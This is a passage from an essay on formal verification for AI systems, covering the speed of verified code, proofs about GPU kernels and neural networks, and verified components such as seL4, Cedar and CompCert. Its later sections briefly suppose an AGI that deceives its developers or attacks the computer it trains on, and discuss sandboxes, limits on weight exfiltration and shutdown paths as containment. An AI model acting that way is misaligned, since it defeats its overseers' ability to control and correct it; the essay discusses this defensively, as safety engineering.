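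| Verified ML-KEM | HOL Light | Includes optimised assembly | 1.5 to 2.8 times as fast as previous implementations | The assembly computes the right results |
| AWS authorization engine | Dafny | Java | 3 times as fast as the old Java engine | The Dafny program agrees with its specification |

The fastest verified programs are fast because they are low-level code. *s2n-bignum*'s developers wrote the assembly first and proved it correct afterwards. EverCrypt reaches OpenSSL's speed with the help of assembly, and even its C code comes from a subset of F* that resembles C. Amazon's team wrote its engine in a part of Dafny that resembles Java, partly because the speed of the standard compiler's output was hard to predict. Programs written in a more convenient style, such as those in Lean and CakeML, tend to be slower, by a factor of about two in the one case that allows a direct comparison.

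The proof still contributes something to speed, because it lets developers attempt optimisations that would otherwise be too risky. Few people would add assembly code scrambled by an optimiser to a cryptographic library if they could only test it. Amazon's engineers had become reluctant to optimise the old authorization engine because a mistake might have affected customers everywhere. Measuring how much of the improvement came from this willingness to optimise would require a comparison with a similarly skilled team that did the same work without proofs.

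Selection bias makes these results look better than those of a typical project. Amazon required the new authorization engine to be at least as fast as the old one. If it had been slower, Amazon would probably still be running the old engine, and there might have been no paper. Similarly, a cryptographic routine that a library's maintainers reject might never lead to a paper. The comparisons between CompCert and GCC are less affected because Wang and colleagues included every program that met their criteria. These comparisons are also the least favorable of the C and assembly results.

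How much this matters depends on what premise 5 means. If it means that no existing language can produce verified code that runs at full speed, EverCrypt refutes it, however many failures went unpublished, because one counterexample is enough. The premise could also mean that no existing language lets people write large programs of any kind in a comfortable style, prove them correct and run them as fast as good C. Nothing measured here refutes that version. The implementation of Amazon's engine is only 2,751 lines of Dafny, and the cryptographic routines are smaller still. For programs hundreds of times that size, the successes show that parity is possible in the parts where speed matters most, but they don't show how often a team would succeed if it aimed for parity throughout the program.

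## Machine-learning software: training code, GPU kernels and learned weights

An AI system spends nearly all its running time in a small part of its code. Developers could therefore use slower, verified code for the rest without slowing the whole system much. But the small part has to stay fast, and a network's behaviour comes mostly from its weights, which aren't code.

### Where the time goes

A typical system has four layers:

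- Python code organises the work. It loads data, starts each operation and saves the results.
- A tensor compiler turns a description of the network into operations that suit the hardware. A tensor is an array of numbers with any number of dimensions, so a matrix is a tensor with two.
- GPU kernels, small programs that run in thousands of parallel threads on a graphics processor, do nearly all the arithmetic.
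- The learned weights are the numbers that the kernels combine with the input.

Most of the arithmetic in machine learning is matrix multiplication. Multiplying two 10,000 × 10,000 matrices takes 10¹² multiplications and about as many additions. A GPU that does 10¹⁵ operations a second needs 2 milliseconds for this. The line of Python that starts the job might take 10 microseconds, or 0.5% of that time.

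Suppose developers replace one part of a system with a verified version. If the part took a share *f* of the original running time and the new version takes *k* times as long, the whole system takes

(1 − *f*) + *f* × *k*

times as long as before. If the Python layer takes 1 per cent of the time and its replacement is ten times slower, the total is 0.99 + 0.10 = 1.09. If the kernels take 95 per cent of the time and their replacements are only twice as slow, the total is 0.05 + 1.90 = 1.95.

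The formula assumes that the parts run one after another, but Python often prepares the next operation while the GPU is still running the current one. If Python takes 10 microseconds to prepare each operation and the GPU takes 2 milliseconds to run it, preparation could take 100 times as long, or 1 millisecond, without delaying anything. If it took 1,000 times as long, or 10 milliseconds, the GPU would be idle 80 per cent of the time.

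A fairly slow proof language would therefore be good enough for the code that organises the work. Premise 5, that no existing language is both verifiable and fast, matters mainly for the kernels.

### Certigrad

In *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics* (2017), Selsam, Liang and Dill describe Certigrad, a system for training neural networks that they wrote and verified in an early version of Lean. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how badly the network performs. To choose each adjustment, the system computes a gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss changes with each weight.

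Bugs in gradient code are hard to notice, because noisy data or a badly chosen network can also cause poor results. Suppose a programmer believes that the derivative of log(1 + *eˣ*) is 1/(1 + *eˣ*). When the programmer tries to prove this, Lean reduces the claim to 1/(1 + *eˣ*) = *eˣ*/(1 + *eˣ*). The right-hand side is the correct derivative. The two sides are equal only at *x* = 0, so a test at that point would have missed the bug.

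Certigrad handles networks that make random choices, so it estimates the gradient from random samples. Its main theorem is that these estimates are unbiased, which means that their average over all the random choices is the true gradient:

E[estimate] = ∇ E[loss]

The theorem covers every network built from Certigrad's components, provided the network meets conditions such as having the necessary derivatives. Selsam and colleagues first proved the theorem for a very simple program. They then wrote a faster program that reuses intermediate results and proved that the two are equivalent. The faster program initially had two errors, which they found while trying to prove it correct.

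The proof rests on three assumptions. One is that the laws of calculus the developers wrote down as axioms are true. This is risky because a single false axiom makes everything provable. For example, if *x*/*x* = 1 held for every *x*, including zero, then 0 would equal 1, since 0 = 0 × (0/0) = (0 × 0)/0 = 0/0 = 1. The developers deliberately left some conditions out of their first axioms, and adding them later required no change to the program.

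The proof also assumes that numbers are exact, although the program uses rounded floating-point numbers. The last assumption is that the matrix operations, which are performed by an unverified C++ library called Eigen, behave as specified in the proof.

Selsam and colleagues timed Certigrad training a small network to reconstruct images of handwritten digits. On two processor cores, Certigrad took 7 per cent longer for each pass through the data than TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, and the loss fell at the same rate.

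This is weak evidence of how fast Lean code runs, because Eigen did most of the computation. If the equivalent TensorFlow code took, say, 1 per cent of the running time, the verified code could have taken eight times as long and still produced the same 7 per cent slowdown, since 0.99 + 0.01 × 8 = 1.07. On a GPU, the matrix operations would take less time, so slow Lean code would matter more. Certigrad is good evidence that people can verify the code that organises training with only a modest loss of speed, but it doesn't show whether verified matrix arithmetic can be fast.

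### Tensor compilers

A tensor compiler makes programs faster by replacing expressions with ones that have the same value but need less computation. Suppose *A* and *B* are matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, and *x* is a list of 10,000 numbers. Computing (*AB*)*x* takes about 10¹² multiplications, but computing *A*(*Bx*) takes 2 × 10⁸, or 5,000 times fewer. If a replacement rule is wrong, the compiler can introduce the same error into every network it compiles.

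*TensorRight* (2025) uses an SMT solver to verify these rules automatically. It checks rules from XLA, a compiler that Google uses for machine learning, and its proofs cover tensors of any size. According to *Axon* (2026), an earlier project used Coq to verify changes to the order of computation in Halide, a language for fast image processing. One such change splits a large loop into blocks that fit in fast memory. *Axon* itself presents a compiler that uses SMT-verified rules to turn ordinary array code into optimised code for an AI chip.

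A proof about a rule doesn't cover the code that applies the rule, lays out memory or emits instructions. This leaves much of the compiler in the trusted base. *Verification of Compiler-to-Accelerator Mappings for Machine Learning Accelerators* (2026) addresses one of the remaining steps, translating the compiler's operations into the chip's.

### GPU kernels

Kernels are harder to verify because their threads run at the same time. Even two threads with ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and a kernel may have thousands of threads.

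In a typical matrix-multiplication kernel, the threads copy a block of each matrix into fast shared memory, multiply the blocks, and then overwrite them with the next pair. Before overwriting them, the threads have to wait at a barrier until all of them have finished reading. If the programmer forgets the barrier, a fast thread can overwrite numbers that a slower one still needs, which is a data race. The kernel may still pass every test if the threads happen to finish reading in time on the GPU used for testing.

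Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *LARK*, present a system in which AI agents prove in Lean that a kernel computes the same function as a short program in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. The system works as follows:

1. A fixed translator, which involves no AI, turns the kernel into a Lean description of what it does to the GPU's memory and registers.
2. Lean checks a proof that between barriers no thread writes to a location that another thread reads or writes. The order of the threads then makes no difference, so the rest of the proof can treat them as running one after another.
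3. An agent groups the individual operations into loops and larger segments, and proves that the grouped version is equivalent to the original.
4. Agents prove that the segments together compute the PyTorch function.

If an agent makes a mistake in a proof, Lean rejects the proof. The AI model GLM 5.3 completed proofs for ten of twelve basic kernels written in PTX, a low-level instruction language for Nvidia GPUs. Claude Opus 5.5 verified all five kernels in a more complex set. One of these was FlashAttention, a fast method for computing attention, which is a central operation in the transformer networks behind large language models. Zhang and colleagues also made 42 faulty kernels by changing one detail of a verified kernel, and the system rejected every one.

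They then tried ten kernels from open-source projects, most of them libraries for running language models, and verified nine. The tenth had a data race in which one thread reads a number while another may be changing it. The kernel never uses that number, so the race is harmless, but LARK rejects harmless races too. Most of these proofs apply to slightly altered kernels, some of which, for example, treat a 64-bit index as a 32-bit one.

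The proof doesn't change the kernel, so in the slowdown formula *k* is 1. Low-level PTX code was no harder to verify than CUDA, Nvidia's higher-level language. GLM 5.3 proved ten of the twelve basic kernels in PTX and nine in CUDA. Half of the PTX kernels ran faster than their CUDA counterparts, and the rest were within 5 per cent. These results are evidence against the stronger version of premise 3, that developers have to write the program in a language designed for proving, because the kernels are in the GPU makers' own languages and only the proofs are in Lean.

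Writing the proofs takes a lot of computing. Opus 5.5 read an average of 107 million tokens (pieces of text) for each of its five kernels. A company that runs a kernel on thousands of GPUs could probably afford this, but it would be expensive for a developer who tries hundreds of variants a day.

The trusted base is also larger than the phrase "verified kernel" suggests. It includes the model of the GPU, whose operations Zhang and colleagues tested on real hardware, and the Lean description of the PyTorch function, which an AI agent wrote and which has only been tested. Memory in the GPU model is unlimited, so a kernel could pass verification and still write past the end of its real memory.

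*ProofWright* (2025) reports a much faster method, in which AI agents verify CUDA kernels in about three minutes each. The proofs cover memory safety as well as the absence of races. *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (2026) points out that an AI model translates the kernel into Rocq and nothing verifies the translation. If the model makes a mistake, the proof may be about a different kernel. LARK avoids this problem by using a fixed translator.

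### Exact numbers and rounded ones

Certigrad's and LARK's proofs treat numbers as exact, but GPUs round them. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, neighbouring numbers near 100 million are 8 apart, so (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Even switching from (*AB*)*x* to *A*(*Bx*) can change the result slightly.

Zhang and colleagues rely on tests to check rounding. This is reasonable for most networks, which tolerate small errors, but a proof about exact numbers doesn't rule out a kernel that overflows or loses all its precision. *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* extends proofs of this kind to floating-point arithmetic.

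*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) describes a library for building, training and verifying neural networks in Lean. Like Certigrad, the library comes with a proof that its gradients are correct for exact numbers, and it covers many more of the operations in modern networks. It also has a bit-by-bit definition of 32-bit floating-point arithmetic that can run as a program.

One step in designing a small neural controller took about 0.015 seconds in ordinary Python and about 1,212 seconds in the Lean version that used a bit-by-bit definition of floating-point arithmetic. The Lean version took about 80,000 times as long, though it also computed an extra bound, which may account for part of the difference. A processor adds two floating-point numbers with one instruction, while the definition has to take each number apart, line up the digits, add them and round the result.

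At that rate, code that originally took 1 per cent of the running time would make the whole system about 800 times slower. The bit-by-bit definition is useful for checking a calculation but not for running a large network. TorchLean can call CUDA kernels for speed, and George and colleagues list as an assumption that those kernels agree with the Lean definitions.

Lean's proof checker has been unable to reason about Lean's own fast floating-point numbers, but this may be changing. *FloatLib* (2026), which presents verified floating-point arithmetic in Lean, cites logical models of floating-point numbers in Lean 4.34.0. If developers can connect such models to what a GPU does, they could prove things about rounding and still run the fast kernels.

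### Why correct code is not enough

Even if developers prove every line of code correct, from the Python to the kernels, they still won't know whether the network behaves well. A proof about a matrix-multiplication kernel covers every possible matrix, so it applies equally to the weights of a helpful network and a harmful one and can't distinguish between them. A proof about the training code has the same limit, because a system can compute every gradient correctly and still learn something its developers didn't want.

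Even bug-free code will reproduce a trained network's mistakes. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe three networks that recognise traffic signs, two of which were right on more than 95 per cent of ordinary German signs. The annual competition tests neural-network verifiers, which are tools that prove claims about a particular trained network. It gave them 45 claims that small changes to an image could not alter a network's answer. The best tool refuted 36 by finding a change that did, and no tool proved any.

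### What neural-network verifiers prove

A neural-network verifier takes a trained network, a set of inputs and a claim about the outputs. It tries to prove that the claim holds for every input in the set or to find a counterexample. The most common claim is that the network gives the same answer for every image close to a given one.

This is easy to prove for a linear classifier, which gives each possible answer a score that is a weighted sum of the pixels. Suppose an attacker can change each pixel by at most ε. The lead of the top answer over a rival can then shrink by at most

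ε × (|*d*₁| + |*d*₂| + … )

where *dᵢ* is the difference between the two answers' weights for pixel *i*. If the lead is larger than this for every rival, no allowed change can alter the answer. George and colleagues tried this on a linear classifier for handwritten digits. It was right on 349 of 360 images, and Lean confirmed for 318 of them that no change of up to 0.02 per pixel would make it wrong.

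Deeper networks are not linear. In many of them, each neuron computes a weighted sum and outputs it, or zero if it is negative. A verifier can work out a range for each neuron, layer by layer, but ranges ignore how the neurons depend on each other. Suppose two neurons always output the same number, between 0 and 1, and a third subtracts the second's output from the first's. The result is always 0, but from the ranges alone the verifier can conclude only that it lies between −1 and 1. Such errors grow from layer to layer. On 30 claims about a small digit-recognising network, TorchLean's range method proved none, while a method that also tracks how neurons depend on the input proved six.

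The verifier can get an exact answer by splitting the problem into cases. Each case assumes whether each neuron's sum is negative, which makes the network linear and much easier to analyse. But *n* undecided neurons give up to 2ⁿ cases. Each network in ACAS Xu, a well-known set for aircraft collision avoidance, has just 300 neurons but could require 2³⁰⁰ cases, the same as the number of states in the 300-bit machine described earlier. Good verifiers avoid nearly all of these cases by computing tight bounds first and splitting only where the bounds aren't good enough, but no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

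### How large a network they can handle

The 2026 competition ranked 13 tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines bounds with case splitting and runs on GPUs. It settled all 18 claims about VGGNet-16, an image classifier with 138 million weights, so the number of weights is not the only thing that determines whether a claim can be settled. Some of the claims concerned changes to a single pixel, which leave no doubt about whether most neurons are active, while others allowed changes to all 150,528 input values.

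Transformers are harder to verify because attention multiplies computed numbers together. The competition used two vision transformers that their designers had deliberately kept small. They had two and three layers and classified only about 60 per cent of images correctly. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 claims about them, with up to 100 seconds for each. The designers had removed the easiest claims, so the share would have been higher on an unfiltered sample. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200. This result needs independent confirmation, because the designers had also removed the images for which they had found a counterexample, which makes false reports of proof hard to detect.

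The competition's closest test to language models involved recognising when users ask for medical advice or ask whether they are talking to a robot. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small network with about 4,000 weights classifies the list. The two best tools proved or disproved all 1,080 claims about the small network, 662 of which were false. These results do not cover the language model, which may have millions of times as many weights.

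The verifiers can also be wrong. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 answers from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one from α,β-CROWN that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. The tools don't have to supply a machine-checkable proof when they report that a claim holds, though the organisers want to require one eventually. This could work as it does in TorchLean, where an outside program that hasn't been proved correct searches for good bounds, and Lean accepts the result only after checking the bounds itself.

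The competition grew from eight teams in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) to eleven in 2026. But even a much faster verifier would need a precise claim to check, such as "no small change to this image alters the answer". As in the earlier discussion of specifications, nobody has an equally precise version of "this system never helps to make a bioweapon".

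### Using an understanding of the network

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what algorithm a network's weights implement. Knowing that algorithm may give a verifier shortcuts that it would miss if it treated the weights as an unstructured set of numbers. In 2024, Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues used this kind of understanding to write shorter proofs about very small transformers.

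Their networks learned to find the largest number in a short list, the same task as `Largest`. For lists of four numbers from 0 to 63, a computer can try all 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible lists. For lists of 20 numbers, there are about 10³⁶ possibilities, which is too many to try.

A network of this kind mostly works by giving more attention to larger numbers and then copying the number that gets the most. A proof that establishes these two facts with enough margin can cover huge numbers of lists at once. The proofs gave a lower limit on the share of lists that the network gets right. In general, the better the researchers understood a network, the shorter the proof and the closer this limit came to the true share.

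The weights also contain small irregularities that don't seem to follow any pattern. A short proof has to allow for the worst case for each of them, and the errors add up from step to step. This was a problem in networks with one layer and will probably be much worse in networks with a hundred.

### Turning a network into a program

Tegmark proposes turning a network's knowledge into ordinary code, which developers would verify and run instead of the network. This would avoid proofs about weights. Because the proof would be about the extracted code, mistakes by the extraction tool wouldn't matter, and developers wouldn't need to show that the code matches the network exactly.

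His example is the addition of binary numbers. A small network reads two numbers one pair of digits at a time, starting from the right, and learns from examples to output the digits of the sum. To do this it has to remember whether to carry a one. A tool can look for the few distinct states in the network's memory and list what the network does in each. The result is a program like this:

```
def add(a, b):      # equally long lists of bits, lowest first
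    carry = 0
    out = []
    for x, y in zip(a, b):
        total = x + y + carry
        out.append(total % 2)
        carry = total // 2
    return out + [carry]
```

The proof uses an invariant, as the proof of `Largest` did. After *i* steps, the number formed by the output digits so far, plus carry × 2ⁱ, equals the sum of the two numbers formed by the last *i* digits of each input. Each step preserves this because `total` always equals the new output digit plus twice the new carry. The program is therefore correct for numbers of any length, including numbers far longer than those the network was trained on. It is also much faster than the network, which needs many multiplications for each digit.

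Binary addition is nearly the most favourable example possible, because the network has to remember only one bit, the specification is a line of arithmetic, and people already knew the algorithm. In 2024, Eric Michaud, Tegmark and colleagues tested an automatic extraction tool on 62 small algorithmic tasks, and it produced a correct program for 32 of them. That is an achievement for an early tool, but it failed on almost half the tasks, even though small networks can learn them.

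A large language model encodes an enormous number of facts, exceptions and rough associations in its weights. Nobody knows whether these can be written as a program much shorter than the weights. If they can't, the "extracted code" might be a table of billions of numbers with a short program to read it, and proving things about it would be as hard as proving them about the original weights. Most of what a language model does also has no specification.

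If extraction worked for a whole AGI, *f* in the slowdown formula would be close to 100 per cent, and the case for a language that is both verifiable and fast would be strongest. The adder gives some reason for optimism about speed, but it is weak evidence about a program that has to replace a language model.

### Training before there is a proof

The proposal also has a timing problem, because developers must train the network before they can extract its algorithm, and training requires running the network repeatedly. Developers now train some models by letting them use software tools and rewarding success, so a model may act on other computer systems long before its training ends.

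Training a network before proving anything about it is harmless if the network only adds numbers, but if it is as capable as an AGI, an unproven AGI is already running. If that AGI can deceive its developers or attack the computer it is training on, a proof about the extracted code may come too late. Even perfectly verified training code doesn't prevent this, because it runs whatever network the training produces.

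Developers could extract each ability early, from narrow networks that are too weak to be dangerous, and combine the resulting programs. This would avoid training a dangerous network, but it assumes that an AGI's abilities can be learned separately, and today's most capable systems learn them together. Developers could also train the dangerous network inside a sandbox, a restricted environment that controls which files, programs and computer networks it can reach. A sandbox is ordinary software with a specification that people can write down, so it is a much better candidate for a proof than the network inside it. Developers would still have to decide what to do with the network's answers.

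## Case reports: verifying only the critical components, and the bugs that remained

Proving only the small components on which safety depends, such as a sandbox, takes far less work than proving a whole AI system correct. If this is good enough, the case for a new language is much weaker, because such components are usually short and take up little running time.

Verifying only the critical components requires isolating them from unverified code. Suppose a verified program checks every message that leaves a computer and stores "allow" or "refuse" in memory. If unverified code can write to that memory, it can change "refuse" to "allow", and the proof about the checker no longer guarantees that refused messages are blocked.

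It also needs a narrow interface, because the proof has to cover every way in which the two parts can communicate. A checker that receives one short message at a time is much easier to verify than one that shares a database with the code it polices. And somebody has to be able to write the specification. Several parts of an AI system look like reasonable candidates:

| Component | A requirement people can state | What a proof would leave open |
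|---|---|---|
| Operating-system kernel | A program can change only the memory it has permission to change | Faulty hardware |
| Sandbox | The model's tools can reach only the listed files and network addresses | Whether the list is right |
| Access control | A request succeeds only if a rule permits it and no rule forbids it | Whether the rules are sensible |
| Cryptography | The routine computes the standard function | Who has the keys |
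| Weight storage | At most 1 gigabyte a day leaves the server that holds the weights | What that gigabyte contains |
| Shutdown path | The processors lose power within a second of a valid signal | Copies elsewhere, and whether anyone sends the signal |

The requirement for weight storage is a simple rule that would make theft slow. If a server can send out only 1 gigabyte a day, a thief would need almost three years to copy a network with a trillion one-byte weights, which takes up 1,000 gigabytes. The rule suits a research server better than one that answers questions for millions of people, which may have to send out far more than 1 gigabyte a day.

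Most of the other components depend on the kernel, which has full control of the hardware and keeps programs apart, so if the kernel fails, the sandbox does too.

### seL4

seL4 is a microkernel, which means that it leaves file systems, networking and even device drivers to ordinary programs, and provides little more than memory protection, scheduling and messages between programs. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, describe a kernel of 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, with 200,000 lines of proof in Isabelle. The proof covered 7,500 of the C lines, according to Trustworthy Systems, the research group that created the kernel. That is about 27 lines of proof for each verified line of C.

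The central theorem is that the C code never does anything its specification doesn't allow. To prove it, the team matched states of the C program with states of the specification, much as translation validation matches source code with machine code. Whenever the C code can move from *s* to *s*′, the specification must allow a move from the matching state *σ* to some *σ*′ that matches *s*′. For example, when the kernel adds a thread to a queue, the specification adds an item to a list and the C code changes some pointers. The proof has to show that the changed pointers represent the specification's new list.

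The team spent most of its effort proving invariants, more than 150 in all. One is that if an object in the kernel refers to a second object, the kernel can locate the first from the second. The kernel relies on this to clear every remaining reference to an object when it deletes that object.

The choice of languages bears directly on premise 5, that no existing language offers both proof and speed. The developers first wrote a prototype in Haskell, which a tool translated into Isabelle, and then rewrote the kernel by hand in C. Running the Haskell version would have required a runtime system much larger than the kernel, and translating it automatically into C would have lost most opportunities to tune the code. These developers didn't find one language that offered both either, so they used several to get proof and speed. Klein and colleagues conclude that writing the Haskell prototype first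 saved money.

Designing and writing the seL4 kernel took 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20, with 11 spent on seL4 and 9 on tools and libraries that other projects could reuse. Using and porting the kernel had exposed 16 bugs in its C code before the team began the proof about that code. The proof exposed another 144, many of them simple typing mistakes.

Klein, Andronick and colleagues later extended the proof in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*. They used translation validation to connect the C code to the machine code, so nobody has to trust the compiler on supported processors. They also proved that the kernel enforces access control. A program can act on an object only if it holds a capability, a token that identifies the object and what the holder may do with it. If the system hands out capabilities correctly, a program can't change another program's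 data without permission.

Speed was a goal of seL4 from the start. A microkernel passes messages constantly, because programs must request services from each other that a larger kernel would provide itself. In 2009, a one-way message took 224 processor cycles in seL4, compared with 206 in a similar kernel that passed messages using hand-written assembly. The proof did not yet cover the fast C code that seL4 used for this, but the later work verified it.

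The seL4 Foundation's *Performance* lists 419 cycles for calling another program and 431 for the reply on a 1.9 GHz Arm processor, or about 0.45 microseconds in total. If an AI agent's tools made 1,000 of these round trips across a protected boundary each second, they would use about 0.045 per cent of one processor core's time. The Foundation, which maintains the kernel, claims that seL4 is 2 to 10 times as fast as any other microkernel on key benchmarks. It concedes that independent comparisons are scarce, but even a much smaller lead would show that a verified kernel needn't be slow.

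### What seL4's proof assumes, and what it costs to keep

The trusted base is still considerable. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* includes these assumptions:

- A few hundred lines of assembly code are correct.
- So are about 1,200 lines of code that start the system.
- The hardware works as the formal model predicts.
- The kernel manages the processor's caches correctly.
- Devices that access memory directly do not overwrite the kernel.

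The last assumption matters a lot for AI because graphics processors access memory directly. A sandbox for a large model would need an IOMMU, extra hardware that limits which memory the graphics processor can reach, and somebody would have to set it up correctly.

AI servers also differ from the machines the proofs cover. The proofs apply only when the kernel runs on a single processor core (Heiser, 2026, *seL4*), though an extension to several cores is in progress. On Intel-type processors, they don't cover the hardware support for virtual machines, which a sandbox on such a server would probably use.

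Keeping the proof up to date takes ongoing work. Small optimisations needed little extra proof. A new system call that combined existing ones took a day to design and write, and less than a week to prove. But a larger change, which added interrupts and new memory structures, took between 1.5 and 2 person-years to re-verify, about a third of the team's verification effort until then. By 2022, there were more than a million lines of proof, according to Andronick's *The seL4 Verification Journey*.

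New features can go unverified for a long time. One example is a variant of the kernel that lets urgent and less urgent tasks share a processor safely. Its verification relied partly on donations, and in *Progress on MCS verification thanks to XCalibyte donation* the seL4 Foundation appeals for more money to finish it. In 2026 the company Proofcraft completed the main proof for RISC-V processors and began adapting it to 64-bit Arm.

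Heiser, one of seL4's creators, writes that verification effort grows with the square of the specification's size. At that rate, a specification ten times as large as seL4's would take 100 times the effort to verify, or 1,100 person-years. If developers could split that system into ten equal, independent parts, each part would take 11 person-years, for a total of 110. Heiser calls a saving like this highly optimistic, since the separate specifications would probably add up to more than the original. Still, the potential saving explains why people who verify software care so much about isolation.

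AI systems that write proofs may change these figures. They would not change the assumptions.

### An attack from inside a helicopter

A proved kernel is useful only if it can protect a system made mostly of unproved code. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, tested this in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. Fisher explains in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that researchers tried their tools on a small quadcopter before Boeing's engineers applied them to the Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself.

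In 2013, professional attackers hired by DARPA broke into the original helicopter's software and could have crashed the aircraft or flown it wherever they liked. Its designers had protected it against accidents but had not planned for an intelligent opponent.

*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes how engineers changed the mission computer, which talks to the ground station and runs the camera:

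1. They put the existing software, including its Linux operating system, inside a virtual machine on top of seL4. This added no security by itself.
2. They split the software among several virtual machines, with as few channels between them as possible.
3. They rewrote the parts that handle communication, encryption and the mission as small programs that run without Linux. The camera and the wireless link stayed in a Linux virtual machine, which everyone expected to have security holes.
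4. They analysed what an attacker could do from each part.

Tens of thousands of permissions determine which components in such a system can communicate with each other, and one wrong permission could create a security vulnerability. A tool therefore generated the permissions from the architecture diagram, along with a proof that they matched it.

In the final test, the attackers had all the code and documentation, and the defenders gave them full control of the camera's virtual machine. In February 2017 the attackers targeted the helicopter in flight, with a safety pilot on board. They disrupted some subsystems but couldn't affect the flight, and the pilot never touched the controls. From the camera's virtual machine, they could only send false data to the mission program, which checked whatever it received.

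The helicopter is good evidence that a system can keep an attack from spreading even when most of the system is unproved. It also suggests that engineers who don't specialize in proof can build such a system, since Boeing's own staff did most of the work.

This case is weaker evidence about how much the proofs contributed. The engineers also separated the programs and made the flight computer accept only authenticated commands. Both changes would have helped even on an unproved microkernel, but nobody flew such a version for comparison. The developers had not fully proved the trusted programs, and wrote some of them in Ivory, a language that prevents crashes and memory errors but does not guarantee correct behaviour. The published account comes from seL4's developers, though the attackers were independent of them.

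The method is also limited to requirements that separation can enforce, such as "the camera can't command the motors". Dividing the system into partitions doesn't help much if safety depends on a large program making good decisions.

### Cedar, where the proof covers a model

Cedar is a language from Amazon for writing rules about who may do what in an application. The basic decision is simple enough to state in one line:

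allow = (some *permit* rule applies) and not (any *forbid* rule applies)

A developer might let an AI agent read everything in a project but forbid it to change the logs. The agent then can't change them, no matter how many other rules people add.

Amazon wanted production code that ordinary programmers could write and tune, so it wrote the code in Rust without proving it correct. It also wrote a simpler model of the code, first in Dafny and later in Lean, and proved properties of the model. Amazon compares the two through differential random testing, in which a program generates random rules and requests, gives them to both versions, and reports any disagreement.

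*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) reports that Amazon's proofs exposed four bugs in the component that checks rules for mistakes. Random testing, including tests of parts that the model leaves out, exposed 21 more across Cedar.

The tests are still weaker than a proof about the Rust code. If the two versions disagree on one in a billion of the inputs the generator produces, a hundred million tests have only about a 10 per cent chance of finding a disagreement, and 3 billion tests have about a 95 per cent chance. No number of tests will find a disagreement on inputs the generator never produces, and attackers look for such inputs, as Omohundro warned.

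Users run an ordinary Rust program rather than the model, so the model can be slow as long as the tests finish, which is what matters for premise 5. Amazon's larger authorization engine has the stronger guarantee, because Amazon compiles the running program from the verified Dafny code.

### Where testers found bugs

Researchers have also deliberately looked for bugs in verified software. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, a program that generates random C programs. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers and ran the compiled versions. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler had a bug. Over three years, they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to the compilers' developers.

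They found a few in CompCert, the verified compiler, including one that this function exposes:

```
int bar(unsigned x) { return -1 <= (1 && x); }
```

The expression `1 && x` gives 0 or 1 as a signed integer. Both are greater than −1, so the function should always return 1. CompCert treated the comparison as unsigned. In 32-bit unsigned arithmetic, −1 becomes 4,294,967,295, which is greater than 1, so the function returned 0.

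This bug and five similar ones were in CompCert's front end, which reads the C program and had no proof at the time. Two others involved a number too large for the space a PowerPC instruction reserves for it. CompCert's formal description of the processor omitted the size limit. The assembler caught the mistake, so no wrong program resulted.

Yang and colleagues found no wrong-code bugs in the verified middle part of CompCert, though they found such bugs in every other compiler they tested. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* quotes them as saying they had devoted about six CPU-years to the search. CompCert's main developer responded by extending the proof to cover part of the front end.

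Distributed systems, in which several computers cooperate over a network, gave a similar result. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined IronFleet and two systems verified in Rocq, Verdi and Chapar. They found 16 bugs:

- 11 in the shim layer, the unproved code that connects the verified program to files, the network and the operating system
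- 3 in the specifications
- 2 in the tools that ran the verification

They found no bugs in the distributed protocols that the proofs covered. Some of the bugs they found elsewhere crashed servers or gave users wrong results, and a bug in a verification tool can make a failed proof look like a success.

The shim layer connects the verified code to the outside world, about which the proof makes assumptions. A proof may assume, for instance, that reading a saved file returns what the program last wrote there. If the shim treats every failure to open a file as if the file did not exist, a restarted server may lose its record of the promises it made to other servers, and the verified protocol will then run correctly but from the wrong state.

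This is a problem for anyone who hopes to verify a small core and pay little attention to what surrounds it. A sandbox around an AI system would have shims for every file, device and network connection that the model's tools can use. Once developers know that the remaining bugs are likely to be in that layer, they can test it much more thoroughly.

### The 2026 audits of seL4

According to the seL4 Foundation, nobody has found a functional-correctness defect in seL4's verified code since the team finished the proof in 2009. Testers and users have found small defects in every class of unverified code, including the boot code, and in the assumptions about hardware.

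The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) lists a critical flaw that let a program with certain permissions crash the whole system on 32-bit Arm processors. The flaw affected verified configurations and was present in all earlier versions.

A program could ask the kernel to clean up the processor's cache for a piece of memory. The kernel didn't check whether that memory was still accessible. If it wasn't, the processor raised an error while the kernel was running, and the system stopped. The proof didn't catch this because it assumed that cache operations never affect the kernel's behaviour.

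The Foundation therefore doesn't count the bug as a failure of the proof. That is logically fair, though the distinction would matter less to a user whose machine crashed. The missing check appears to belong in the kernel's ordinary code, so the claim of "no defects in verified code" depends partly on how one assigns blame. Systems built with the Foundation's standard frameworks were not exposed, because these frameworks don't give components the permissions needed to trigger the bug.

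The same release fixed a worse flaw in unverified code for virtual machines on Intel-type processors. A malicious virtual machine and a malicious program managing it could together run any code with the kernel's full powers. Anyone using that configuration to confine an AI agent would have had much less protection than the term "verified kernel" suggests.
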